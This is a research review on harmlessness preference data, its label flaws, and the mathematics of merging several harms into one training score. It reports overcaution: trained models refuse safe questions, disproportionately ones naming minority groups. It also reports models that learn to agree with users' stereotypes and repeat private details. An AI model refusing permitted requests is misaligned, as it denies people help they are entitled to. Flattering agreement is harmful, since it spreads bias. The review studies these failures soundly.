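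The test was XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones. Each model answered every prompt 25 times. The table shows the percentage of replies counted as refusals.

| Model | Safe prompts: helpful only | Safe: full | Safe: filtered | Unsafe prompts: helpful only | Unsafe: full | Unsafe: filtered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 large | 0.1 | 33.7 | 23.2 | 0.1 | 61.2 | 49.2 |
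| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1 | 16.0 | 17.2 | 1.4 | 44.2 | 39.3 |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1 | 26.0 | 21.4 | 1.0 | 62.5 | 59.3 |

Training on the full dataset made all three models refuse far more unsafe prompts and reduced abusive language. When GPT-2 large was given toxic text to continue, it produced toxic text at least once in 25 tries for 54% of prompts after helpfulness training, but for only 16% after full training. But full training also caused over-refusal, which means declining requests that are safe to answer. For example, when the fully trained Pythia model was asked how to terminate a contract, it output an apology and a statement that it didn't understand the question.

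In a second test, the auditors inserted each of the 50 identity terms into 25 safe XSTest prompts about groups of people. GPT-2 large, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of the prompts with "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but only 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". These differences roughly follow the training data, where "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness prompts, among the cooking and history questions, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness prompts, where workers were trying to get abusive replies.

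### What the filtered data tests

The filtered version tests whether the models had learned to associate identity terms with harm. If so, removing the prompts that contain those terms should reduce refusals of safe questions about the groups they name. It did for almost all the terms. On XSTest, refusals of safe prompts fell by about 11 percentage points in GPT-2 large and 5 in OPT, but rose slightly in Pythia.

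This supports the explanation but doesn't establish it. The filtered models also refused unsafe prompts less often, by 12 points in GPT-2 large, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals. Chehbouni and colleagues didn't try removing the same number of pairs at random, and they don't report how much results vary across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences in OPT and Pythia could be noise.

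The filtering also had a drawback in GPT-2 large, where the share of toxic prompts that drew a toxic continuation rose from 16% to 24%. The other two models showed no significant change. The data that made GPT-2 large less abusive therefore also seems to have made it less willing to answer harmless questions about minorities. This is a tension between offense and fairness, and a harmlessness score would show only the net effect.

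### How other researchers used the dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues chose 100 papers that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant among those citing the dataset, and dropped four that were inaccessible or barely mentioned it. Fewer than half were about safety. By their list, only 16 of the papers used the data, and eight of those used it to compare training algorithms without studying harm.

Half of the papers mentioned a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually as an unavoidable consequence of making models safe. Anthropic's researchers had presented it as a limitation of their data. The auditors accept that the two goals sometimes conflict, as when someone asks how to kill a person. But refusing a safe question because it contains the word "Muslim" doesn't make a model safer, and the auditors think that calling this a trade-off excuses the failure.

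They recommend addressing each problem separately, with expertise specific to it, and linking it to harm that people actually suffer. They argue that a model that refuses prompts containing the word "killing" is annoying at worst, but one that refuses prompts containing the names of minorities adds to existing inequality. They also want developers to consider safety from the start of a project.

### Weaknesses of the experiment

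The three models are small and were already old when the audit appeared. Chehbouni and colleagues chose them because newer models have usually had safety training that would obscure the effect of the dataset. This choice makes it easier to attribute the results to the dataset, but the size of the effect may differ in better models.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of benign prompts overall. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who was proud to be Jewish. So the pattern exists in newer models, though at much lower rates than in GPT-2 large. However, the study doesn't trace the refusals to any particular dataset, and Qwen-2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba,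 refused only 0.4% of XSTest's safe prompts. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusals of toxic prompts also vary with the group under attack, so some groups get less protection from abuse than others.

Al Hasan and Biswas also found almost no correlation between how often a model refused benign prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones (r = −0.03). This fits the auditors' view that over-refusal is not simply a consequence of making models safer, although a comparison across models can't rule out a trade-off when training a single model.

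The audit's method of detecting refusals is weaker. The auditors searched replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model fails to interpret a question. The word "sorry" occurred in 20% of outputs from the fully trained GPT-2 large and 0.1% of those from the helpfulness version, and the auditors noticed that many of these outputs were apologies for not understanding. Counting them as refusals inflates the apparent gain in safety on unsafe questions, though it hardly matters on safe ones, where the user gets no answer either way. Al Hasan and Biswas rejected keyword matching because it handles partial refusals badly, and used two AI judges instead.

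The first training step probably made the confusion worse because the models imitated the preferred replies before any comparison took place. In the harmlessness sample, 88% of those replies were either useless or harmful. A reward model that learns only from comparisons would not have treated them as examples to copy.

### Bundling or bad data?

Poor data could explain much of what Chehbouni and colleagues attribute to bundling harms together. None of their models was trained on a dataset that separated them, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

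Later audits have confirmed that the labels are poor. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched all 160,800 training pairs for labels that conflicted with those of similar prompts. They measured how much seeing a similar pair changed a language model's confidence in the human label, then sent the most unusual cases to an AI judge. They found contradictory and reversed labels. In the separate test set, aligned models disagreed with the labels confirmed as wrong 73% to 83% of the time. But repairing or removing the flagged training pairs improved accuracy by only 0.5% to 0.6%, so clearly reversed labels are probably a small part of the problem.

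How bad the data looks depends heavily on who or what defines harm, and it looks worse when filtered by an automatic classifier than it does in the audit. *SAFER* (2025) kept only pairs in which a safety classifier rated the preferred reply safe and the rejected one harmful, which left about 1,300 of 161,000 pairs. The audit's percentages imply that the preferred reply did no harm in about 24,000 harmlessness pairs, so the classifier probably rated most of the rejected replies safe as well.

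Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used an AI judge and found that 87.2% of rejected replies in their sample of the Anthropic data were safe. That figure isn't comparable with the audit's, because their sample of 49,388 pairs is larger than the whole harmlessness portion and must include many ordinary requests for help. Their result for a newer dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, is more informative. They found that 82.2% of the preferred replies were unsafe, because "preferred" again meant only the safer of two replies.

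Separating the harms doesn't prevent this illusion of choice. Annotators for BeaverTails, another preference dataset, checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, yet 45% of the preferred answers were harmful, according to Chehbouni and colleagues. The chipmaker NVIDIA kept a single safe-or-unsafe label for its model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and avoided the problem by pairing a safe reply to each harmful prompt with an unsafe one. It also included needless refusals among the rejected replies. The illusion therefore comes from how developers collect pairs, and they can fix it without labelling specific harms.

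The link between identity terms and refusals doesn't depend on bundling either. Al Hasan and Biswas note that classifiers built only to detect toxicity have long had the same fault, because the texts they learn from mention some groups mostly in abusive contexts. A dataset devoted to hate speech might even strengthen the association. A separate test of fairness exposed the fault, which is a good argument for measuring harms separately but a weaker one for training on them separately.

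Other parts of the criticism would apply even if every label were accurate. The labels would still leave out the reason for each choice, and people would still read the word "harmful" differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that an annotator can apply their own reading of such a word consistently, so checks for careless work miss the problem. Carelessness matters too. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from two other datasets, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

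*Helpful or Safe?* offers a way to tell random labeling errors from separate values combined into one label. UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, contains ratings of replies on four qualities, none of them safety, and a widely used version reduces the ratings to one winner per prompt. On 500 random pairs, scores from two general-purpose reward models matched that winner 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, but those from a scorer trained on safety matched it only 45.2% of the time. Random errors would have lowered agreement with all three. The labels seem to contain a consistent but unstated choice between values, though the choice is between helpfulness and safety, not between two harms.

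Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the audit, although its researchers had already acknowledged some of these problems in 2022.

*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu, 2026) proposes a way to make the reasons for each label visible. A language model records specified attributes of each prompt and reply, and fixed rules turn these into a verdict and then a preference, so anyone can recompute the label from the stored record. In a small trial with 465 pairs, training lowered refusals of benign prompts from 45.2% to 40.8% and of toxic prompts from 86.1% to 85.0%. Lyu cautions that a reproducible label can still be wrong, because the language model may have misjudged the attributes.

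## What is lost when one score stands for several harms?

Even with accurate labels, reducing several harms to one number loses information, and the method used to combine them can determine which reply scores better.

Suppose a user writes that a friend has just sent a goodbye message, and asks for help finding the friend's home address. Reply A helps find it. Reply B declines and gives the number of a crisis line. One can write the harms of each reply as a list, with privacy harm first and physical danger second, each on a scale from 0 to 10:

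A = (4, 1)

B = (0, 5)

These scores are illustrative. Reply A reveals a person's address without their consent, to a user who may not really be their friend. Reply B keeps the address private but makes it less likely that anyone reaches the person in time.

### Weighted sums and the worst single harm

A weighted sum multiplies each harm by a weight that reflects its importance and adds the results. The worst-harm rule uses only each reply's largest harm. Under both methods, a lower score is better.

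| Method | Reply A | Reply B | Better reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum, equal weights | 4 + 1 = 5 | 0 + 5 = 5 | Tie |
| Sum, privacy counts double | 8 + 1 = 9 | 0 + 5 = 5 | B |
| Sum, danger counts double | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 + 10 = 10 | A |
| Worst single harm | 4 | 5 | A |

Reply A has 4 more points of privacy harm than reply B and 4 fewer points of danger, so under a weighted sum the better reply depends on which harm has the larger weight. Under the worst-harm rule, the scale for each harm acts as its weight. If a developer had scored danger from 0 to 5 instead, reply B's 5 would become 2.5, and the rule would favor B. The rule also treats a reply that scores 5 on one harm and 0 on the other as no better than a reply that scores 5 on both.

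Suppose reply A scores 4 for privacy harm and 1 for risk to life, while reply B scores 0 and 5. Both total 5, as do many other combinations, so someone who sees only the totals can't tell a breach of privacy from a risk to life. Equal totals also may not mean that the replies are equally harmful. If reply A's privacy harm fell to 3.9, the equal-weight sum would favor A, but a person torn between the two replies would probably still be torn. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that certain values have no common unit.

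Ranking the replies separately under each harm would avoid the need for a common unit, but combining those rankings creates another problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options satisfies a short list of conditions that all seem reasonable. Arrow was writing about voters, but his proof also applies when the rankings come from different harms.

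### Learning a score from split votes

Developers who train on preference pairs usually write down neither lists nor weights. Suppose 60% of labelers think of privacy and choose reply B, while 40% think of danger and choose reply A. Training with the Bradley-Terry formula looks for the gap between the two rewards, d = r(B) − r(A), that matches these labels:

1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = 0.6

exp(−d) = 0.4 / 0.6

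d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Suppose instead that every labeler considers both harms, leans slightly toward B, and would choose it six times out of ten. The labels are again 60% for B and the gap is again 0.41, so a developer can't tell from the score whether two groups disagree or everyone shares a mild preference. The second case is plausible. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labels range from stable preferences to answers that people give without having any preference.

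Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that anonymous either-or labels reveal only the overall share who choose each reply, even with unlimited data. They considered changing the questions by asking the same labeler twice or letting labelers decline to choose. Their formulas give these figures for the friend's address, with a third case in which most labelers can't decide and effectively choose at random.

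| What labelers think | Choose B | Two labelers disagree | One labeler, asked twice, gives different answers | Decline to choose, if allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% always choose B, 40% always choose A | 60% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone leans slightly toward B | 60% | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 80% can't decide, 20% always choose B | 60% | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The three cases look identical in the first two columns of figures, which are all that ordinary preference data can provide, yet they need different responses. A developer might average out the noise in the second case, but should look for the source of the conflict in the first.

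The proof assumes that a labeler's second answer is independent of the first, which is optimistic because people remember what they said. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data. They also point out that labelers may keep disagreeing because they read the task differently rather than because they hold different values. Asking twice would therefore show that labelers disagree, but not that they disagree about privacy and danger.

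The next stage of training can magnify this gap of 0.41. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for an idealized version of that stage, in which training multiplies the odds of writing B rather than A by exp(β × 0.41). β is larger when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weaker. If the model was equally likely to write either reply before this stage, it writes B 60% of the time when β is 1 and about 98% of the time when β is 10. Many developers also take a majority vote before training, which would record B as the unanimous choice and remove from the data the 40% who were worried about the friend's life.

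### Hidden context and Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. In the friend's address example, the hidden context is whether a labeler was thinking of privacy or danger. It could also be the labeler's income, a passing mistake, or the instructions that came with the task.

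They proved that a reward model trained on such labels ranks replies by a voting rule called Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. With two replies, this gives the same result as a majority vote, but with three or more the results can differ.

Suppose a reply C, with harms of (7, 1), gives the friend's address, workplace and daily routine. Labelers who think of privacy rank the replies B, A, C. Labelers who think of danger rank them A, C, B, because C reveals more than A and makes nobody safer. The table shows the percentage of labelers who prefer the reply on the left to the reply at the top.

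| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply A | 50 | 40 | 100 | 63 |
| Reply B | 60 | 50 | 60 | 57 |
| Reply C | 0 | 40 | 50 | 30 |

Reply A now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% of labelers still prefer B to A. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these percentages puts A about 0.31 ahead of B, whereas B was previously 0.41 ahead. The reward model would predict that 58% of people prefer A to B, when only 40% do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern, in which five people rank three colors and red wins even though three of them like blue best.

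This happens because a single score per reply can't match every comparison separately. The best fit makes each reply's average predicted win rate equal to its actual average win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

The result means that rankings in harmlessness data depend partly on what the language model tends to write, because labelers compare replies that the model wrote. A model that often produces replies like C would make A look better. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, but it requires someone to decide which replies count as similar.

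Borda count tends to favor a reply that most people find tolerable over one that a majority finds excellent and a minority finds terrible. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, one option is worth 10 points to 60% of people and nothing to the rest, an average of 6. Another is worth 3 points to 90% of people and 1 point to the rest, an average of 2.8. The first option has the higher average and would win a majority vote, but the second has the higher Borda count, 0.60 to 0.57. Favoring the widely tolerable option may be desirable when the other would seriously harm a minority, but the labels don't record how much is at stake for anyone.

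For the same reason, no method can reliably recover average harm from comparisons alone. Suppose labelers are evenly split between replies A and B. Those who choose B may find A mildly indiscreet, while those who choose A think B could lead to a death. Or those who choose B may know of a stalker, while those who choose A see only a small risk in waiting. The labels would be the same in both situations, although A does less harm on average in the first and B in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove the general result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the finding to direct preference optimization, which also follows Borda count, so skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

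Borda count also gives labelers a reason to lie. If the labelers who think of privacy falsely ranked C above A, A's count would fall to 43 and B would come first again. Crowdworkers probably have little interest in doing this, but an organized group of users giving feedback might.

The theorem assumes ideal conditions: plenty of data and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models score new replies using patterns learned from old ones, which can make the scores worse. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can give the lower score to a reply that every labeler prefers, which Borda count would never do.

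Sometimes no ranking fits the labels. Suppose three equal groups of labelers each care about a different harm. From best to worst, the first group ranks three replies P, Q, R; the second ranks them Q, R, P; and the third ranks them R, P, Q. Two thirds of the labelers then prefer P to Q, two thirds prefer Q to R, and two thirds prefer R to P. All three replies get the same Borda count, so the scores show a tie even though a clear majority prefers one reply in every pair. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative in the survey by Halpern and colleagues, trains directly on the pairwise majorities without scoring each reply. In this case it would have the model write each reply a third of the time, which at least preserves the disagreement.

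### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should predict a range of possible scores for each reply, which they call distributional preference learning. In one version the model predicts an average, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability that a person prefers B to A is then

P(B preferred to A) = Φ((μ(B) − μ(A)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In another version, the model gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores.

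Estimating the spread requires comparisons beyond a single pair of replies. The 60% for reply B fits a small difference in averages with a small spread, but it also fits a difference and spread that are both ten times as large. If a reply sometimes beats excellent replies and sometimes loses to poor ones, its spread is probably wide.

To test the idea, they trained reward models on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, where the hidden context was whether a label concerned helpfulness or harmlessness. The prompts usually revealed which, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data according to the opposite goal. This relabeling makes the test cleaner, but it also makes the conflict between the two goals stronger than in the original data.

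They then measured how much of the variation in scores the text of the replies could explain, from 0 to 1. A lower figure means more hidden context. For the version with averages and spreads, the figure was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. The method therefore detected the conflict between the two goals even though the labels weren't marked by goal. The other version also gave a lower figure for harmlessness than for helpfulness, 0.53 against 0.63. A mix of several values in the harmlessness labels could explain this, but so could noisier labels.

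The spread can also change which reply ranks higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 32.1% of pairs when it ranked replies by their average score, but in only 13.4% when it ranked them by a near-worst-case score. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with both rankings. In the example of the friend's address, ranking by the near-worst case would count against any reply that some labelers consider terrible, whichever harm they have in mind.

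Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied real disagreements in two datasets where several people labeled each pair of replies. Labelers' preferences diverged in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, mostly over things like length, format and ambiguous prompts. They then tested whether reward models could detect these pairs. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The training method from Siththaranjan and colleagues scored 0.55 and 0.57, but was much worse than ordinary models at predicting which reply people preferred. Improved versions scored between 0.58 and 0.65 and mostly matched the ordinary models' accuracy. Work on such models continues, for example in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026).

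So far, a distribution is only a little better than a single score at flagging disagreement, and it doesn't explain the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues count careless answers as hidden context too, so a wide spread for reply A could mean that privacy conflicts with safety, or only that labelers were tired.

### When merging loses nothing

A single score is adequate when harms rise and fall together across the available replies, because a developer can then merge them without changing any decision. Suppose a stranger with a grudge asks for the same address. Helping might have harms of (6, 6), while declining has harms of (0, 0). Declining is better under any positive weights and under the worst-harm rule, and labelers will agree whether they think of privacy or danger.

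Merging also does not harm the choice between replies when everyone agrees on the weights. If all labelers thought privacy should count double, reply B would be better by 9 to 5, with no conflict to hide. Labelers can still make mistakes, but Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if the random variation is the same for every reply, and not too unusual in shape, the learned scores rank replies in the same order as their true averages. However, the agreement has to hold for all the requests a model receives. Someone who counts privacy double when an employer asks about a worker's health may not do so when a friend's life is at risk.

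Different harms don't always rise and fall together when a model is trained. Li and colleagues trained four models with up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless dataset and tested each harm separately. On average, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and leaks of private details by 12%, while toxicity hardly changed. The share of immoral acts the models failed to recognize fell from 57% to about 39%. Most of the increase in stereotyping came when the models learned to imitate preferred replies, and most of the increase in leaks came later, when they learned from comparisons.

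A single average of these results would have hidden the fact that one harm changed a lot while another barely changed. However, the study doesn't show that reducing one harm caused another to increase. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness pairs taught the models to agree with users, including users who stated a stereotype.

### Merging before and after deliberation

A defender of the single score can reply that a model has to write something. However carefully developers list the harms, someone has to rank reply A against reply B, and a score provides only that ranking. This is correct, and it means developers can't keep the harms separate forever, but it doesn't settle when they should merge them.

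An ordinary preference pair combines the harms before anyone has discussed them. The labeler weighs privacy against danger in a few seconds and records only the preferred response. Everyone who works with the data afterwards, including the developer who could change the policy, starts from that combined judgment. Listing the harms separately first would let people discuss which matter more in this situation and look for better options before choosing.

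The order matters because a developer can get ideas for new replies from the list that they can't get from the total. If they saw only that two replies tied at 5, they might pick one at random or collect more labels. From (4, 1) and (0, 5), they can tell that a reply needs to get help to the friend without giving the user the address. Reply D could urge the user to call the emergency services, who can often trace the friend themselves, and offer to help explain the situation. If its harms are (1, 2), it beats both A and B under every method in the first table. Value sensitive design likewise recommends treating a conflict as a constraint on the design.

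Developers can postpone part of the merging even with ordinary preference pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training a model to predict what share of people prefer one reply to another, and choosing a voting rule afterwards. From the same percentages for replies A, B and C, Borda count can select A while the Copeland rule, which counts how many other replies each one beats by majority, selects B. A developer could compare the two rules, or switch between them, without collecting new labels. However, some rules need more than these percentages, and the percentages still leave out people's reasons for their preferences.

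*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes that labelers also record why they prefer a reply, whether it breaks any constraint, and whether it affects people other than the user. For the friend's address, the data would show 60% choosing B for privacy and 40% choosing A for safety, so developers would not mistake the split for a mild preference. They could still train on the preferences in the usual way, or use the reasons to train several rewards.

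Late merging has drawbacks. Labels with reasons take longer to collect, and labelers may give a respectable reason for a choice they made on instinct. A model also can't consult the public before each reply, so most deliberation has to happen in advance, about types of request rather than individual ones. Sometimes no reply like D is available. If the emergency services can't be reached, someone still has to choose between exposing the address and leaving the friend without help, and the list of harms doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

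## Does reducing one harm make another worse?

Reducing one harm in a language model often makes another worse, but most of the cases that researchers have measured look avoidable. They seem to come mainly from faulty labels or from side effects of training, and only occasionally from values that really conflict. A tension between harms can have three sources:

- **A clash of values** lies in the situation itself, as with the friend's address when nobody can reach the emergency services. Better training can't remove it.
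- **A flaw in the labels** teaches the model the wrong lesson. Suppose labelers tend to mark comments as toxic when they mention Muslims. A model that learns to avoid toxic text will then also avoid Muslims as a subject. Correct labels would remove this tension.
- **Interference** arises inside the model. A language model stores what it has learned in one large set of numbers, its weights, so an adjustment that teaches it to guard phone numbers may also change how it responds to stereotypes. A different way of training might prevent this, even with the same labels.

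The source of the tension determines the remedy. When two values conflict, someone has to decide which should give way. That would be a mistake when the tension is a side effect of training, because a better method might protect both values. The best evidence about the source comes from experiments that change one thing, such as a few of the weights, and check whether the tension goes away. Few researchers have run these experiments, so the source is often uncertain.

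### Offense and fairness

Some of the earliest evidence concerns offensive language. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tried four ways of making GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. The first was to train it further on nontoxic comments. The second, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it wrote. The third, GeDi, combined the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. The fourth was to have the model write ten continuations and keep the least toxic.

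They then measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. The calculation uses the probability p that the model gave to each successive word:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model that gives every word a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on nontoxic tweets in White-aligned English, but 4.3-fold on nontoxic tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

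Xu and colleagues found that the gap between dialects grew as they increased GeDi's strength. The untreated model's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. With strong detoxification, it was almost 400 times as high. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln p, so the ratio exaggerates the change. The gap in the average itself grew from about 1.1 to about 6.0, which is still more than a fivefold increase.

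Crowdworkers found a similar pattern when they compared the models' continuations of 100 half-finished tweets, 50 in each dialect, with continuations from untreated GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but writing quality fell more when the prompt was in African-American English. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often on those prompts as on the others.

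Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labels in the collection of online comments that taught all four methods what counts as toxic. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and the names of minority groups appear unusually often in toxic comments, much as they do in the harmlessness prompts of Anthropic's dataset. This would explain why four different methods went wrong in the same way. However, the experiment didn't test this explanation directly by including a version with corrected labels.

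DeepMind researchers got a similar result by filtering the training data. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) removed web pages that an automatic classifier rated as toxic, then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the pages. Compared with a model trained on unfiltered data, these models were worse at predicting text about every group, especially marginalized groups. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans was the easiest to predict before filtering, and predictions of it worsened the most.

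The classifier had a bias that would produce this result. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the passages by the strictly filtered model that the classifier rated as toxic. When a model had been strongly detoxified, human raters judged most of its passages with very high toxicity scores to be harmless.

Filtering also benefited the people whose dialect it disadvantaged. When Welbl and colleagues gave the models prompts in African-American English, filtering reduced the average toxicity that human raters saw in the continuations from 0.11 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. For White-aligned English, toxicity fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Speakers of African-American English would therefore get less abuse from the filtered model, but the model had also become worse at predicting their dialect, which a toxicity score does not measure.

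Welbl and colleagues think a less biased classifier might remove this trade-off. But even correct labels wouldn't settle every case, because some involve a clash of values. Members of some groups have reclaimed slurs and use them among themselves without giving offense. Welbl and colleagues judged it unsafe for a language model to write such words, since it has no identity, though they accepted that some applications call for a different approach. A model that avoids reclaimed slurs can't fully represent how some people speak, but using them may insult the reader.

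### Newer models and hidden stereotypes

The same tension appears as over-refusal in some newer chat models, which have had far more safety training than GPT-2. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) tested Meta's Llama 2 chat models on non-toxic prompts. Refusals were most common with Muslim names, at 22% for the smallest model, 27% for the middle one and 40% for the largest. The first Llama, which lacked this safety training, always answered. The comparison suggests that safety training caused the refusals, but it doesn't show whether flawed labels or interference was responsible.

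In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) used 9,232 prompts to look for stereotypes that Llama 3 70B doesn't express openly, before and after alignment, the training that turns a raw model into a well-behaved assistant. In explicit prompts, they asked the model how far it agreed that, for example, black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with "revolver" and "wallet". Alignment cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, where an unbiased model would score about 50%, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

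To find out why, Sun and colleagues examined the internal activity of the smaller Llama 3 8B. When the context was ambiguous, the aligned version mostly represented "black" and "white" as colors, whereas the raw version represented both meanings. They suggest that safety training takes effect only when the model represents race. When they replaced the model's activity for the two words with activity from a prompt that was plainly about race, biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. This suggests that alignment made the model less likely to state a stereotype but also changed how it processed the words, which contributed to the biased answers.

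It is less clear that the implicit answers would harm anyone. If the aligned model treats "black" as a color, it may match the word with "revolver" partly because many guns are black. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the aligned model gave biased answers 38.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The increase in implicit bias may also be specific to some models. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) tracked two smaller models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, during alignment training and found that explicit bias fell while implicit bias stayed about the same. There is therefore fairly good evidence that alignment reduces openly stated stereotypes, but mixed evidence that it strengthens hidden ones.

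Reducing one kind of bias can also conflict with reducing another. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines bias spillover, in which training against one kind of bias affects another. Before this targeted training, the three models in the study were usually less accurate when the context settled a question about a person than when it left the answer open. A likely reason is that their earlier safety training had made them hold back whenever a sensitive attribute came up, even when they had enough information to answer fairly.

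### Merged preference data

Li and colleagues trained models on the Helpful and Harmless dataset, and the models became better at recognizing immoral acts but more prone to stereotypes and privacy leaks. Stereotyping rose sharply whether training used a separate reward model or direct preference optimization, so the choice between them is probably not the cause.

Toxicity changed little because two effects roughly cancelled out. Li and colleagues think imitating the preferred replies made the models slightly more toxic, since some of those replies were abusive. Learning from comparisons then made them less toxic, because the rejected reply was usually the worse of the two. A detector rated 5.7% of the preferred replies as highly toxic, compared with 8.6% of the rejected ones.

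Li and colleagues attribute the increases in stereotyping and leaks largely to the helpfulness pairs rather than to the improvement in ethics. These pairs teach a model to agree with users, and may also teach it to do whatever the user asked most recently, such as repeating a confidential detail. If this is right, the labels made the models more compliant, which caused the extra harm. The conflict would then be between helpfulness and harmlessness.

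Li and colleagues checked their explanation with influence functions, which estimate how the error on a test question would change if one training example were given more weight. They picked out examples that seemed likely to do damage, and the estimates mostly matched their expectations. This makes the explanation more plausible, but the paper shows only a few such examples. Training the same models on the harmlessness pairs alone would be a more direct test, because if stereotyping still rose, the helpfulness pairs could not be the whole cause.

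### Privacy and fairness

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, tested more directly whether reducing one harm makes another worse. From the BeaverTails dataset they selected 1,000 examples about privacy and 1,000 about fairness, each a question with a safe answer. They fine-tuned several chat models, training the finished models further on these examples. They then asked each model new questions that invited it to invade someone's privacy or stereotype a group, and used a separate model to judge whether each reply was appropriate. A model's privacy awareness is its share of appropriate replies to the privacy questions, and its fairness awareness is the same share for the fairness questions.

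The table shows results for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B and Meta's Llama2-7B when fine-tuning could adjust every weight. It also shows an alternative in which the researchers removed a few weights that mattered for both subjects.

| Model | Treatment | Privacy awareness | Fairness awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | None | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2-7B | Fine-tuning on privacy | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2-7B | Fine-tuning on privacy and fairness | 0.79 | 0.54 |
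| Qwen2-7B | Removing shared weights | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Llama2-7B | None | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Llama2-7B | Fine-tuning on privacy and fairness | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Llama2-7B | Removing shared weights | 0.84 | 0.77 |

Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on privacy alone improved its handling of privacy but nearly halved its fairness awareness. Adding an equal number of fairness examples recovered only part of that loss. On Llama2-7B, the combined training made both scores worse. Training on privacy alone also worsened Qwen2-7B's handling of other harms. For example, its share of appropriate replies to requests for toxic content fell from 0.67 to 0.45.

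A clash of values is an unlikely explanation, because a model doesn't have to stereotype anyone in order to keep a social security number secret. Qian and colleagues suspect interference. Some weights affect both subjects, and training for one may push them in the wrong direction for the other. To find these weights, they used the gradient, which shows how quickly the model's error changes as a weight changes:

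importance = average of |weight × gradient|

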